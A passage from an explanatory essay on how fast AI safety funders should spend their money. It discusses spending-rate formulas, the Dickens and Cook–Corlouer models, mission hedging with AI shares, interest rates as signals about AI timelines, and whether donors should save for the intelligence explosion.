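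Every rate so far assumes that money becomes useless on arrival, and changing that assumption can remove most of the reason to spend quickly. The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published estimate, keeps η = 1 and a constant hazard. It uses φ for the value of spending after arrival as a share of what the same spending would be worth in an unchanged world. If φ is 0.1, doubling a year's giving after arrival adds a tenth as much good as it would have added without AI.

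The calculation again adds up useful years. Before arrival, the funder expects 1/(δ + λ) of them, which is 9.1 years at a discount rate of 1% and a hazard of 10%. After arrival, an unlimited future adds 1/δ, or 100 years, at full value. The funder multiplies this by φ, and by λ/(δ + λ), which is 0.91 here, to allow for the wait. The total is

(1 + λφ/δ) / (δ + λ)

and the best rate is one divided by that:

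spending rate = (δ + λ) / (1 + λφ/δ)

With φ = 0.1, the years after arrival add another 9.1 to the total. The funder should therefore give at half the rate it would choose if money became useless. The table keeps δ at 1% and also shows the expert panel's hazard and the low end of the AI Futures range:

| Value of money after arrival | λ = 2.9% | λ = 10% | λ = 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 3.9% | 11% | 39% |
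| φ = 0.1 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| φ = 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At φ = 1, arrival doesn't affect the best spending rate, which equals the funder's discount rate, δ. At φ = 0.1, raising the hazard from 2.9% to 38% multiplies the best rate by less than three, compared with ten when φ is zero. However high the hazard, the best rate can't exceed δ/φ, which is 10% in this row. Funders who disagree about timelines might therefore disagree less about spending than they think, if they agree that money keeps a little of its value after arrival.

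That result depends on the unlimited future after arrival. At a discount rate of 1%, even a tenth of the usual value adds up to a lot over a century. If money stays useful for only five years after arrival, the best rate with a 10% hazard is 10.5% at φ = 0.1 and 7.4% at φ = 1. So a funder needs to judge both how useful money will be after arrival and how long it will stay useful. A higher discount rate also raises the best rate, because it gives less weight to later years. With an unlimited future and φ = 0.1, raising δ from 1% to 2% raises the best rate from 5.5% to 8%.

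φ can be above one. Donors who want to save for the intelligence explosion believe that money will be worth more during it than now, at least for a short time. If φ is 10 for five years after arrival and zero afterwards, the best spending rate at the same 10% hazard is 1.9%.

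## What do models built for AI safety spending recommend?

The formulas so far value each year's giving separately. They fit safety work poorly, because its value depends on everything funders have built up by the time transformative AI arrives, including research, trained people and political influence. Two models that start from this idea produce very different spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the donor Michael Dickens calculates rates of at most 5% a year, while Cook and Corlouer calculate rates of up to 35%.

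### Dickens: enough research before an unknown date

In Dickens's model, all AI safety donors decide together, once a decade, how much to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. Making AGI safe takes some unknown total amount of research. If AGI arrives before the donors have funded enough, everyone dies. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors can spend their remaining money on whatever is useful then.

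The donors choose their spending to make this total as large as possible, summed over the next twenty decades:

P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(R is enough research) × ln(W)

R is what funders have spent on research so far, and W is the money they have left. The logarithm means that each doubling of leftover money adds the same amount of good. Both the time until transformative AI arrives and the amount of research needed follow a log-normal distribution, in which a value more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half of it.

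With a median arrival date of about 2050, the donors spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely. Their spending peaks at about 3% of their capital a year when the median is within a few decades. If the median passes without AGI, they slow down, because in this distribution, the longer AGI has taken, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be. With a median 100 years away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that.

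These rates are low largely because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier draft it had none, and donors spent much more each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens changed this because donors with only one use for their money will obviously spend a lot on it, and he wanted to know whether short timelines still matter when donors have another use for it. One reader objected that donors should maximise humanity's chance of survival, since their leftover money is trivial compared with humanity's whole future. Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of what the world would be like after AGI.

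As Dickens describes it, the formula also depends on the unit of money. Extinction scores zero, and survival with $4 billion left scores 8.3 if donors count in millions of dollars but 22.1 if they count in single dollars. Doubling the leftover money adds 0.7 either way. Survival is therefore worth 12 doublings to donors who count in millions and 32 to donors who count in single dollars, so the second group would spend faster. Dickens calls this a toy model and trusts the direction of its results more than the exact numbers.

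### Cook and Corlouer: research, influence and an S-shaped curve

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder divides its money between research, influence and saving. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well and places no value on leftover money.

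Three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year. With money in millions of dollars and the authors' best guesses filled in, they are:

- change in M = r·M − spending on research − spending on influence
- change in R = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03·R
- change in I = c·(spending on influence)^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending give research and influence diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more influence. In the notation of the earlier sections, η is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence.

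Research loses 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence loses 25%, because the companies that the funder knows may lose ground to others. Existing influence makes new influence cheaper, since people listen to those they already trust. But a dollar buys less influence as more groups compete for the same attention. The model uses guesses that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 98% less.

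Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (S), in which plenty of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives is then

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. The curve has the shape of an S. When preparedness is very low, more of it hardly helps. In the middle each addition helps a lot, and near the top there is little left to gain. The funder multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year, discounts the result by 2% a year for unrelated dangers, and adds up all the years.

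In the model, the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and at 8.5% a year in the long run. The model was solved for three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder spends each year from 2022 to 2030. The third column, calculated here from the paper's inputs, shows how far the funder starts from an even chance of success.

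| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places. In every row, later arrival means slower spending, and the difference is greatest when the problem is hard. A funder far down the flat part of the curve gains little from early spending, so if it has time, it saves until it can afford to reach the steep part. About half of the spending goes to influence in each case.

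In the model, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 12–39% over always spending 2% of the money on research and 2% on influence if the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2030, by 6–18% if it is 2040, and by 2–12% if it is 2050. These are relative gains, so a 15% gain turns a 30% chance of success into 34.5%. In a similar version of the model, a funder using the fixed 2% schedule needs about a third more money to do as well as one using the best schedule. For each median, the gain is smallest when the problem is hard. It is only 1.55% for a hard problem with a 2050 median, so a funder who expects that case has little reason to worry about its schedule.

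Even 4% a year was more than funders were spending. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the actual rate in 2022 was at most 3%. Open Philanthropy had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of a fortune of about $17.8 billion. If at least a sixth of that fortune was meant for AI, the rate was below 3%. By similar reasoning, the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, was spending at most 1.9%.

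### How far the results depend on the inputs

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook writes that he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", so it matters how much the model's recommendation changes when the inputs do.

If the money grows by only 5% a year, the funder spends a smaller share, though still more than the 5% it earns. It spends faster if returns diminish less steeply, because a large budget in one year is then less wasteful. It also spends a larger share if it has more money, because it can reach the steep part of the curve right away.

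In the main results, AGI arrives without warning. A variant adds a "fire alarm", a signal that tells the funder exactly when AGI will come. If the signal comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, the chance of success rises by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%. The funder also spends faster before the alarm, rather than saving more money for it. The paper's tentative explanation is that the alarm works like extra money, which brings the steep part of the curve within reach.

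In November 2022, Cook replaced the single guesses for nearly every input with ranges and looked for a plan that did well across all of them. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. He ran few simulations and called the results preliminary, but they are this work's best answer for a funder who doubts the inputs. These rates are well below the 12% of the middle case, partly because a constant rate also has to leave money for the decades after 2030.

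Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the funder holds a stock of "things that grow", including people, skills and trust as well as money. This stock grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later. The funder can use up some of it on urgent work, which loses its value quickly. The best plan uses up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. These figures can't be read as budgets, because the model counts money spent on training a researcher as saving. The funder makes its greatest effort after the most likely arrival date, and one reader wondered whether this strange result was a reason to reject the model. The result follows from the assumed growth, because almost any delay is worthwhile when the stock grows by 20% a year or more.

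### Trammell's criticisms

Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, provided that spending it doesn't change what others do. A funder with only part of the budget is in a game against other funders, as in his own work, and such games soon become too complicated to solve with realistic detail. Cook answered that AI safety funders share a goal, so treating them as one funder is close enough. He was also fairly sure that AI companies weren't responding to safety work by pushing harder on capabilities. Treating funders as one still mostly works for current grants, because Coefficient Giving dominates the field, but it will work less well once Anthropic's co-founders start giving.

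After a quick read, Trammell also judged that the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was the fire alarm, where the result depends on the unit of money. The authors assumed that research spending has a power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. The table shows what this means for $100 million spent on research in a year, ignoring the effect of earlier research:

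| Unit of money | Research before the alarm | Research after the alarm | Before ÷ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The low power was meant to make spending after the alarm much less useful, but because the model counts spending in billions, it makes that spending more useful. This problem affects the gains of 36% and 56% from an alarm. Cook pointed out that it doesn't affect the main results, which include no spending after an alarm. It also doesn't affect his simulations with uncertain inputs, which already treated returns as the same in both periods. He planned to use the same power before and after the alarm, with a multiplier for the difference.

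Another reader thought that spending so much faster would clearly be a mistake, so the model had to be wrong somewhere. He suggested that lavish spending might damage the field's reputation, or that funders were already paying for every project worth funding. The model assumes that there is always another project only slightly worse than the last. Cook and Corlouer accept that this was unrealistic in 2022, when grantmakers were short of staff and of strong projects that could absorb more money. They expected grants to new organisations to ease the shortage, but their model keeps diminishing returns the same every year.

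The paper describes its model's biggest weakness as the omission of research that other people pay for. If universities and companies do most of the useful work, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. That objection is stronger for long timelines, which give others more time to contribute.

### Why the two models disagree

The recommended spending rate is 5% a year in Dickens's model with a median arrival of transformative AI ten years away, and 25–35% in Cook and Corlouer's with a median eight years away. The two-year difference in timelines explains little of that gap.

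The recommendations differ partly because the models make different assumptions about whether money is useful after AGI. Dickens assumes donors can still use it, so they hold some back. Cook and Corlouer assume the funder has no use for it, the same assumption that gave high spending rates in the previous section.

Another cause is how quickly money turns into research. In Dickens's model, any amount of money becomes research immediately, so $1 billion buys the same research in one year as over ten. The only risk of waiting is that AGI arrives first. With Cook and Corlouer's diminishing returns, $100 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A funder who waits can't catch up, so it has to start early. Cook and Corlouer are closer to the truth here, and Dickens himself lists instant research among his unrealistic assumptions.

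Including influence in the model also raises the spending rates that Cook and Corlouer recommend. Influence grows more expensive over time, which favours buying it early, and it fades, so the funder has to keep paying for it. Dickens's model includes only research, not influence.

Investment growth makes the gap look larger than it is. A fund that earns 20% a year and gives away 12% still gets richer, while a fund that earns 5% and gives away 5% stays level. But growth cannot explain the fastest schedules, in which the funder gives away 25–35% a year and its money runs down.

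### What a better forecast is worth

In both models, the best spending rate depends on when transformative AI arrives, so a funder might pay for better forecasts before it sets a budget. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated their value. He compared a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039, the Metaculus median at the time. He then calculated how much a funder gains by updating its timeline and adjusting its schedule to match, judged by its new belief.

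A funder that moves from near-certainty about the later date to near-certainty about the earlier one raises its chance of success by about 40%, and the opposite change raises it by about 20%. In Cook's worked example, the gains are 35% and 20%, about as large as the gain from replacing the funders' actual 2022 spending with the best schedule.

Changing the spending schedule hardly helps when a funder's confidence in the early date shifts by less than ten percentage points, and it helps little even when that confidence moves from 40% to 60%. A foundation therefore needn't rewrite its budget whenever forecasters move their medians by a few months, but it should reconsider when it finds that it was confidently wrong.

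Cook is less clear about which mistake is worse. By the figures above, it is expecting AGI too late. But he also says that people who are very sure of short timelines have the most to gain from checking that view, especially if the problem is hard, because they may be using up money that could have grown. The question made little practical difference at the end of 2022, because funders were spending less than they would have under even the 2039 schedule.

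### What has changed since 2022

The timelines in Cook and Corlouer's model are now out of date. In October 2022, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, and the model's shortest case put the median about eight years ahead. In July 2026, the Metaculus median was October 2032, only six years ahead. Updating the timelines alone would raise the model's best spending rate. Forecasts still vary widely, though. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

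The available money has also changed. The $4 billion was a share of the estimated $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism, $17 billion of which belonged to Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the model's publication. The loss also undermines the 20% growth rate, which was based on the rise in these donors' wealth from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the same figures give growth of about 6% a year, close to the model's most pessimistic case. With less money and slower growth, the best spending rates for 2022 would have been lower than those in the table.

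Since then, wealth from AI has pushed both inputs up again. The Anthropic co-founders' pledges are many times larger than $4 billion, though only a small part may go to safety. Forethought suggests that investments could grow by a factor of 10 to 100, which is far outside the range of growth rates that Cook and Corlouer considered.

In May 2026, Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, returned to the question for his own money, much of which sits in a donor-advised fund. This is a US charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction straight away and lets the grants follow later. He now assumes that money is worthless after the "singularity", his term for the arrival of transformative AI. If he knew it was T years away, he would give an equal share, 1/T, of his starting wealth each year. Because he doesn't know, he divides the money among the possible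 dates according to their probability:

share given in year t = sum, over every date T from t onwards, of P(T) / T

If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, the funder gives 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. With a median arrival time of seven years and a realistic spread of dates, the funder gives about 20% of their wealth in the first year and less each year after that.

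Dickens's 20% rate is four times the highest rate in his earlier model, mainly because the new model assumes money has no use after transformative AI arrives. But his way of dividing the money gives more weight to early arrival dates. The rule from the previous section, one divided by the expected number of useful years, gives 13% and then 7% in the five-or-ten-year example. For a log-normal distribution that produces his 20%, the expected wait is nearly ten years, so the rule gives only about 10%. Dickens also leaves out investment returns, which one reader considered a serious omission when AI shares have risen so fast.

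Other recent models cover AI companies' computing power instead of donors' money, but the choice between early and late safety work is the same. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a company can move computing power from serving customers to safety research. If it gives safety a constant share, it can sustain at most about 15%, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the work early cuts the risk much further, because the company gives up little by serving customers less while it is small and its models are weak, and the early research protects it through almost all of the dangerous period. The percentages depend on the paper's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to donors if early safety research stays useful as AI improves.

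*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows when this result doesn't carry over. The paper compares an early pause for safety research with a later one. Later research can be more productive because stronger AI models can help with it, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But waiting leaves no protection against earlier dangers. In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, research goes out of date at 3% a year however fast AI progresses.

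Cook and Corlouer suggested that a funder who expects AI to help with safety research could assume high returns to spending during the fire alarm. They guessed, however, that money would buy very little research at that stage, because only a few experts inside the leading company would have the information and tools to contribute. The draft figure that Manifund attributes to MacAskill, 5% before the end of 2029, is slower than any of these models suggests when the median estimate for transformative AI is within ten years. It makes sense only if Cook and Corlouer were wrong about what money can buy at the end.

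## How do high returns on AI investments change the spending rate?

If AI shares are about to multiply in value, saving looks like the obvious choice. Whether it is depends partly on how steeply the returns to giving diminish. Take again the funder with a discount rate of 1% and a hazard of 10%, whose money becomes useless when transformative AI arrives. Its effective discount rate is 11%. The spending-rate formula, r − (r − 11%)/η, then produces these rates for an ordinary return of 5% and a very high one of 20%:

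| η | Best rate if r = 5% | Best rate if r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 15.5% |

A higher return makes saved dollars grow faster but also makes the funder richer later, and these effects cancel only at η = 1. At η = 0.5 the faster growth matters more, so the funder saves. At η = 2 the later wealth matters more, so a funder with $100 million does best to give away $15.5 million this year, and still ends the year about 4.5% richer.

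Each extra percentage point of return changes the best spending rate by 1 − 1/η points. At η = 0.5, the best rate falls by one point for each extra point of return and reaches zero at a return of 22%. Above that return, there is no best plan.

Small donors have an η close to zero, so they should save everything if the return is above 11% and give everything if it is below.

### How steeply do returns to safety grants diminish?

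Nobody appears to have measured η for AI safety grants. GiveWell's figure of 1.59 is for people's incomes, so it is little guide to η for research. Cook and Corlouer guess that η is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. With those values and the 11% discount rate, raising the investment return from 5% to 20% cuts the best spending rate from 13.6% to 7.1% for research and from 12.5% to 8.8% for influence.

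In the full model, by contrast, slower growth lowers the best spending rate even though η is below one. This is probably because the model's curve is S-shaped, which makes early spending worth more to a funder that expects to have enough money to reach the steep part.

A grantmaker could estimate its η by ranking the grants it made and the ones it narrowly rejected, then asking what it would fund with twice the budget. If the last dollar of the doubled budget would do about 70% as much good as the last dollar does now, η is 0.5. If it would do half as much good, η is 1, and if it would do a quarter as much, η is 2. η is probably higher for a budget that doubles overnight than for one that doubles over five years, since organisations need time to hire.

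### When high returns and early AI come together

The formula also uses a fixed return that doesn't depend on when AI arrives. This is wrong for AI shares, which would rise most if transformative AI comes soon, and money may be least useful in that case.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives soon. If it does, investments grow tenfold, but each dollar then does only a tenth as much good as it does today. If it doesn't, investments grow 1.5-fold and each dollar does as much good as it does today.

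| | AI comes soon | AI comes later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar grows to | $10 | $1.50 | $5.75 |
| Good done per dollar | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Good done by waiting | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Waiting does only 1.25 times as much good as giving now, even though investments grow 5.75-fold on average, because the tenfold gain occurs only in worlds where a dollar does a tenth as much good. Multiplying the average growth by the average value of a dollar gives 3.2, which is still far too high because the large gains occur in the same worlds where dollars do less good.

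The answer depends heavily on how much good money can do if AI comes soon. If a dollar then does a twentieth of the good it does today, waiting and giving now are equally good. If it does nothing, waiting does 0.75 times as much good as giving now, so the donor should give now despite an average return of 475%. The example also overstates the value of waiting for a large funder, because each dollar would do less good once the funder had ten times as much to spend, especially if other donors' AI shares had grown tenfold too.

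A donor in this position might do better with a quite different investment, such as an asset that loses half its value if AI comes soon and quadruples if it doesn't. Its average return is only 2.25-fold, but waiting would be worth about 2.0, compared with 1.25 for the AI shares, because the asset gains value in the scenario where money is still useful.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means choosing assets that pay off when the donor's cause most needs money. Hauke Hillebrandt argues for it in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*. The standard example is a climate charity that buys oil shares. If the world burns more oil, climate change gets worse, but the charity has more money to fight it. As Dickens explains in *A Preliminary Model of Mission-Correlated Investing*, Roth Tran proved in 2019 that philanthropists whose giving does more good when the world gets worse should invest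 more in harmful companies than they would for profit alone.

For an AI safety funder, shares in AI companies are the equivalent of oil shares. But Roth Tran's assumption is harder to defend here, because fast AI progress makes safety work more urgent but may also leave too little time to spend the gains. In the example above, a dollar does less good if AI comes soon, so mission hedging would mean holding fewer AI shares. If a dollar did twice as much good in that world as today, mission hedging would mean holding more of them, since waiting would be worth 10.75 with AI shares and only 2.5 with the other asset. Two funders who both believe in mission hedging could therefore want opposite portfolios if they disagree about how much good a dollar does when AI comes soon.

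Even where the assumption holds, a hedge is worth buying only if it is better than other investments. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens compared AI shares with the portfolio that offers the best return for its risk, bought partly with borrowed money. Moving a little more money into the hedge usually looked worse, though not always. Hedging looked better if AI shares were very volatile, if they followed AI progress closely, and if he assumed modest returns from the other portfolio. He thought the most obvious improvements to his model would make hedging look worse.

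A portfolio of AI shares also puts the funder's wealth in one industry. Suppose two funds both return 6% a year on average, but the yearly return typically varies by 15 percentage points in one and by 30 in the other. After 20 years, $100 million invested in either fund grows to $332 million on average. The more volatile fund's average depends on a small chance of very large gains, and its median result is $135 million, compared with $265 million for the steadier fund. At η = 1, the funder should compare the medians.

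Many AI safety donors, especially Anthropic's co-founders, already own shares in AI companies. A funder that cares about total spending on safety should count their holdings as well as its own. On that view, the field already has a large mission hedge, and a funder that invests outside AI makes the field's combined portfolio less risky.

Investing in AI companies probably helps them little, which weakens the moral objection that the funder would be financing the companies that cause the risk. Money spent on existing shares goes to the previous owner, and the company gets new money only when it issues shares, as in a private funding round. One reader of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* estimated that donors would have to sacrifice around $10 billion to cut the largest tech companies' output by 1%, and doubted that the cut would be good. A conflict of interest seems a more serious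 problem, because a funder that pays for independent checks on AI companies will find it harder to convince people of its independence if bad results would cost it money.

### What interest rates say about AI timelines

Forethought's forecast that investments may grow 10 to 100 times depends on markets not having priced in transformative AI. If investors already expected it, AI shares would be expensive enough to offer only ordinary returns. A funder can look for signs of that expectation in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

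Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should push real rates up whether it goes well or badly. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect to die, they also have less reason to save. Lenders become scarce in both cases, and the price of borrowing rises. The simplest version is a rule that also goes back to Ramsey:

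real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including any risk of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption. σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and his co-authors use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31%.

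Share prices are a poorer guide. Faster growth may raise AI companies' profits, but it also comes with higher interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. Extinction would make shares worthless, and a government might seize a company that built transformative AI.

Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. A one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of between 0.2 and 1 point, about half a point on average. If the average held, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, though this extrapolates far beyond the data. Expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues claim that higher growth expectations cause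 higher rates, but they had not finished their main causal test, which used announcements of new patents.

The evidence on how extinction risk affects saving is indirect. One study found that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, so shorter expected lives seem to reduce saving.

In the post that the paper builds on, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating the chance of it.

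Economists have since questioned whether growth must raise rates. "Economic growth" covers several things, according to *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Chow and his co-authors accept a related exception, which they credit to Trammell. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay as valuable as it is now, in which case people have no reason to save less.

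Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca make opposite predictions about interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his later paper, which allows for differences between households. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and the extra return on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. If the later model is right, a funder can infer very little about timelines from low bond yields, and shares could earn very high returns even though bonds do not.

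### Do markets now expect fast AI progress?

In August 2026, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). The inflation-adjusted yield on 30-year US government bonds had passed 3%, while expected inflation stayed near 2.4%, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

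AI explains part of the recent rise in long-term yields, but much of the rise comes from borrowing. AI companies and governments are selling huge quantities of bonds, and buyers want higher yields to absorb them. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth. On those estimates, growth hopes account for about a seventh of the rise.

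News about AI has tended to lower bond yields rather than raise them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compared US government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by leading AI companies. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Changes around the other 13 were small and could have been due to chance.

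The pattern did not depend on any single release, but it was weaker in some other tests. It also has several possible explanations. In the simplest model, the average release led investors either to expect about 0.05 percentage points less consumption growth a year or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Under the second explanation, thirty such releases would lower that estimate by about three points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3%, which is hard to believe. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), shows that bond prices cannot reveal which extreme outcome investors have in mind, since money stops mattering both after extinction and in a world without scarcity.

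Good news about AI might also lower yields by making government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that if AI raises growth, the US government can repay its debts more easily, so investors accept a lower return. On this view, yields can fall while hopes for growth rise.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested whether AI news could explain the rise in real rates since 2020. They estimated that the neutral rate, which is the real rate once temporary shocks have passed, had risen by about one percentage point. Over the three-day periods around AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, before the increases of 2026. They also note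 that US central bankers disagree about whether AI raises or lowers rates. Michael Barr raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold prices down, which implies lower rates.

Metaculus forecasts imply an 11.6% chance each year that transformative AI arrives, if it hasn't already. By the reasoning Trammell applied to extinction risk, if investors believed this and expected money to lose its value on arrival, real interest rates would be almost 12 percentage points higher. Long-term real yields are only about 3%. Either investors expect AI much later than Metaculus forecasters do, or they expect money to still be valuable after it arrives.

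A funder who expects early arrival can hope for unusually high returns only if the market turns out to be wrong. The rise in bond yields hardly affects the best spending rate. An extra percentage point of return lowers that rate by one point at η = 0.5 and raises it by half a point at η = 2.

### Who owns income after full automation?

An argument about income distribution gives donors a different reason to keep their investments. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) revives Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution. It argues that Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. More hammers are of little use without more workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each piece earned less and wages rose. If machines can do all the work, owners could keep accumulating capital without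 lowering their returns. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient AI investors would control the galaxies.

If automation raises capital's share of income, a funder that spends money before full automation might give up a growing share of the world's income. But the gain from a change in capital's share alone has a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that owners of capital receive 40% of income today and workers the rest. If owners eventually receive everything, a funder that keeps the same fraction of the world's capital ends up with 2.5 times its present share of income. It gains nothing relative to other owners, whom it may have to outspend if it wants political influence. To gain on them, it has to save more of its income than they do or invest better.

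Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the essay's claims that workers' share of income will fall to zero and that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. Such a tax would also shrink the patient funder's advantage, unless governments exempted charities. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that economists' arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false.

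Trammell has since questioned his own premise in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, where he points out that people want some things partly because humans do them. For example, a concert by even a perfect robot orchestra would not be the same product as one by human performers. If people spend more on such things as they grow richer, workers could keep a sizeable share of income after machines can match them at everything.

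The argument is also less useful to an AI safety funder if full automation is far off. Trammell cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. If that date is right, a funder that expects the dangerous period within ten or twenty years would have to hold its money through that period and for decades afterwards to collect the larger share. The argument is strongest for donors who expect full automation soon after transformative AI and think their property rights will survive it.

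## Should donors save their money for the intelligence explosion?

Money saved until after transformative AI arrives is useful only if there is still something worth funding. The earlier formula represents this as φ, the value of spending after arrival as a share of its value in an unchanged world. Even a φ of 0.1 halved the best spending rate at a 10% hazard. Nobody can measure φ in advance, but the reasons to expect a low or high value are specific enough to check.

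### Why money might be worth nothing afterwards, or far more

Savings would be worthless if humans went extinct. They could also be seized if a government took over the AI companies, or if whoever controlled the strongest AI stopped respecting property. In January 2026, MacAskill and Davidson discussed on Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world during an "industrial explosion", a period of very fast growth in physical production. If it did, donors elsewhere would own only what that country let them keep.

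Even if a donor's savings survive, they can arrive too late to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn of AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space. Once a dictator is secure or the resources have owners, a donor may be unable to change the outcome. They argue that people can't always leave such problems to future AI systems, partly because some problems arise early and some chances to act close early. MacAskill published this sixteen months before he made his case for saving. The two positions are consistent only if a small part of a donor's fortune can pay for the early work.

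Or things may go so well that donations add little. If AI makes medicine cheap and governments pay for safety, donors may have few problems left to solve.

But cheap AI labour could also let each dollar buy much more. A research team that costs $5 million a year today might cost a small fraction of that, and a donor could set up a hundred teams in a week. Land, legal rights, political influence and some other things would stay scarce, and a donor who still had money could bid for them.

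Whether it is better to save a single dollar than to spend it now depends on how much it would grow, the chance that it could still do any good later, and how much good it would do in that case compared with now. Saving is better if the product of these three numbers is above one. With tenfold growth and a 30% chance that money still works, a later dollar must do more than a third as much good as a dollar does today. With hundredfold growth, it must do more than a thirtieth as much. A donor who thinks extinction or seizure is likely can therefore still have reason to save, provided that money remains useful if neither happens.

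### MacAskill's case for saving

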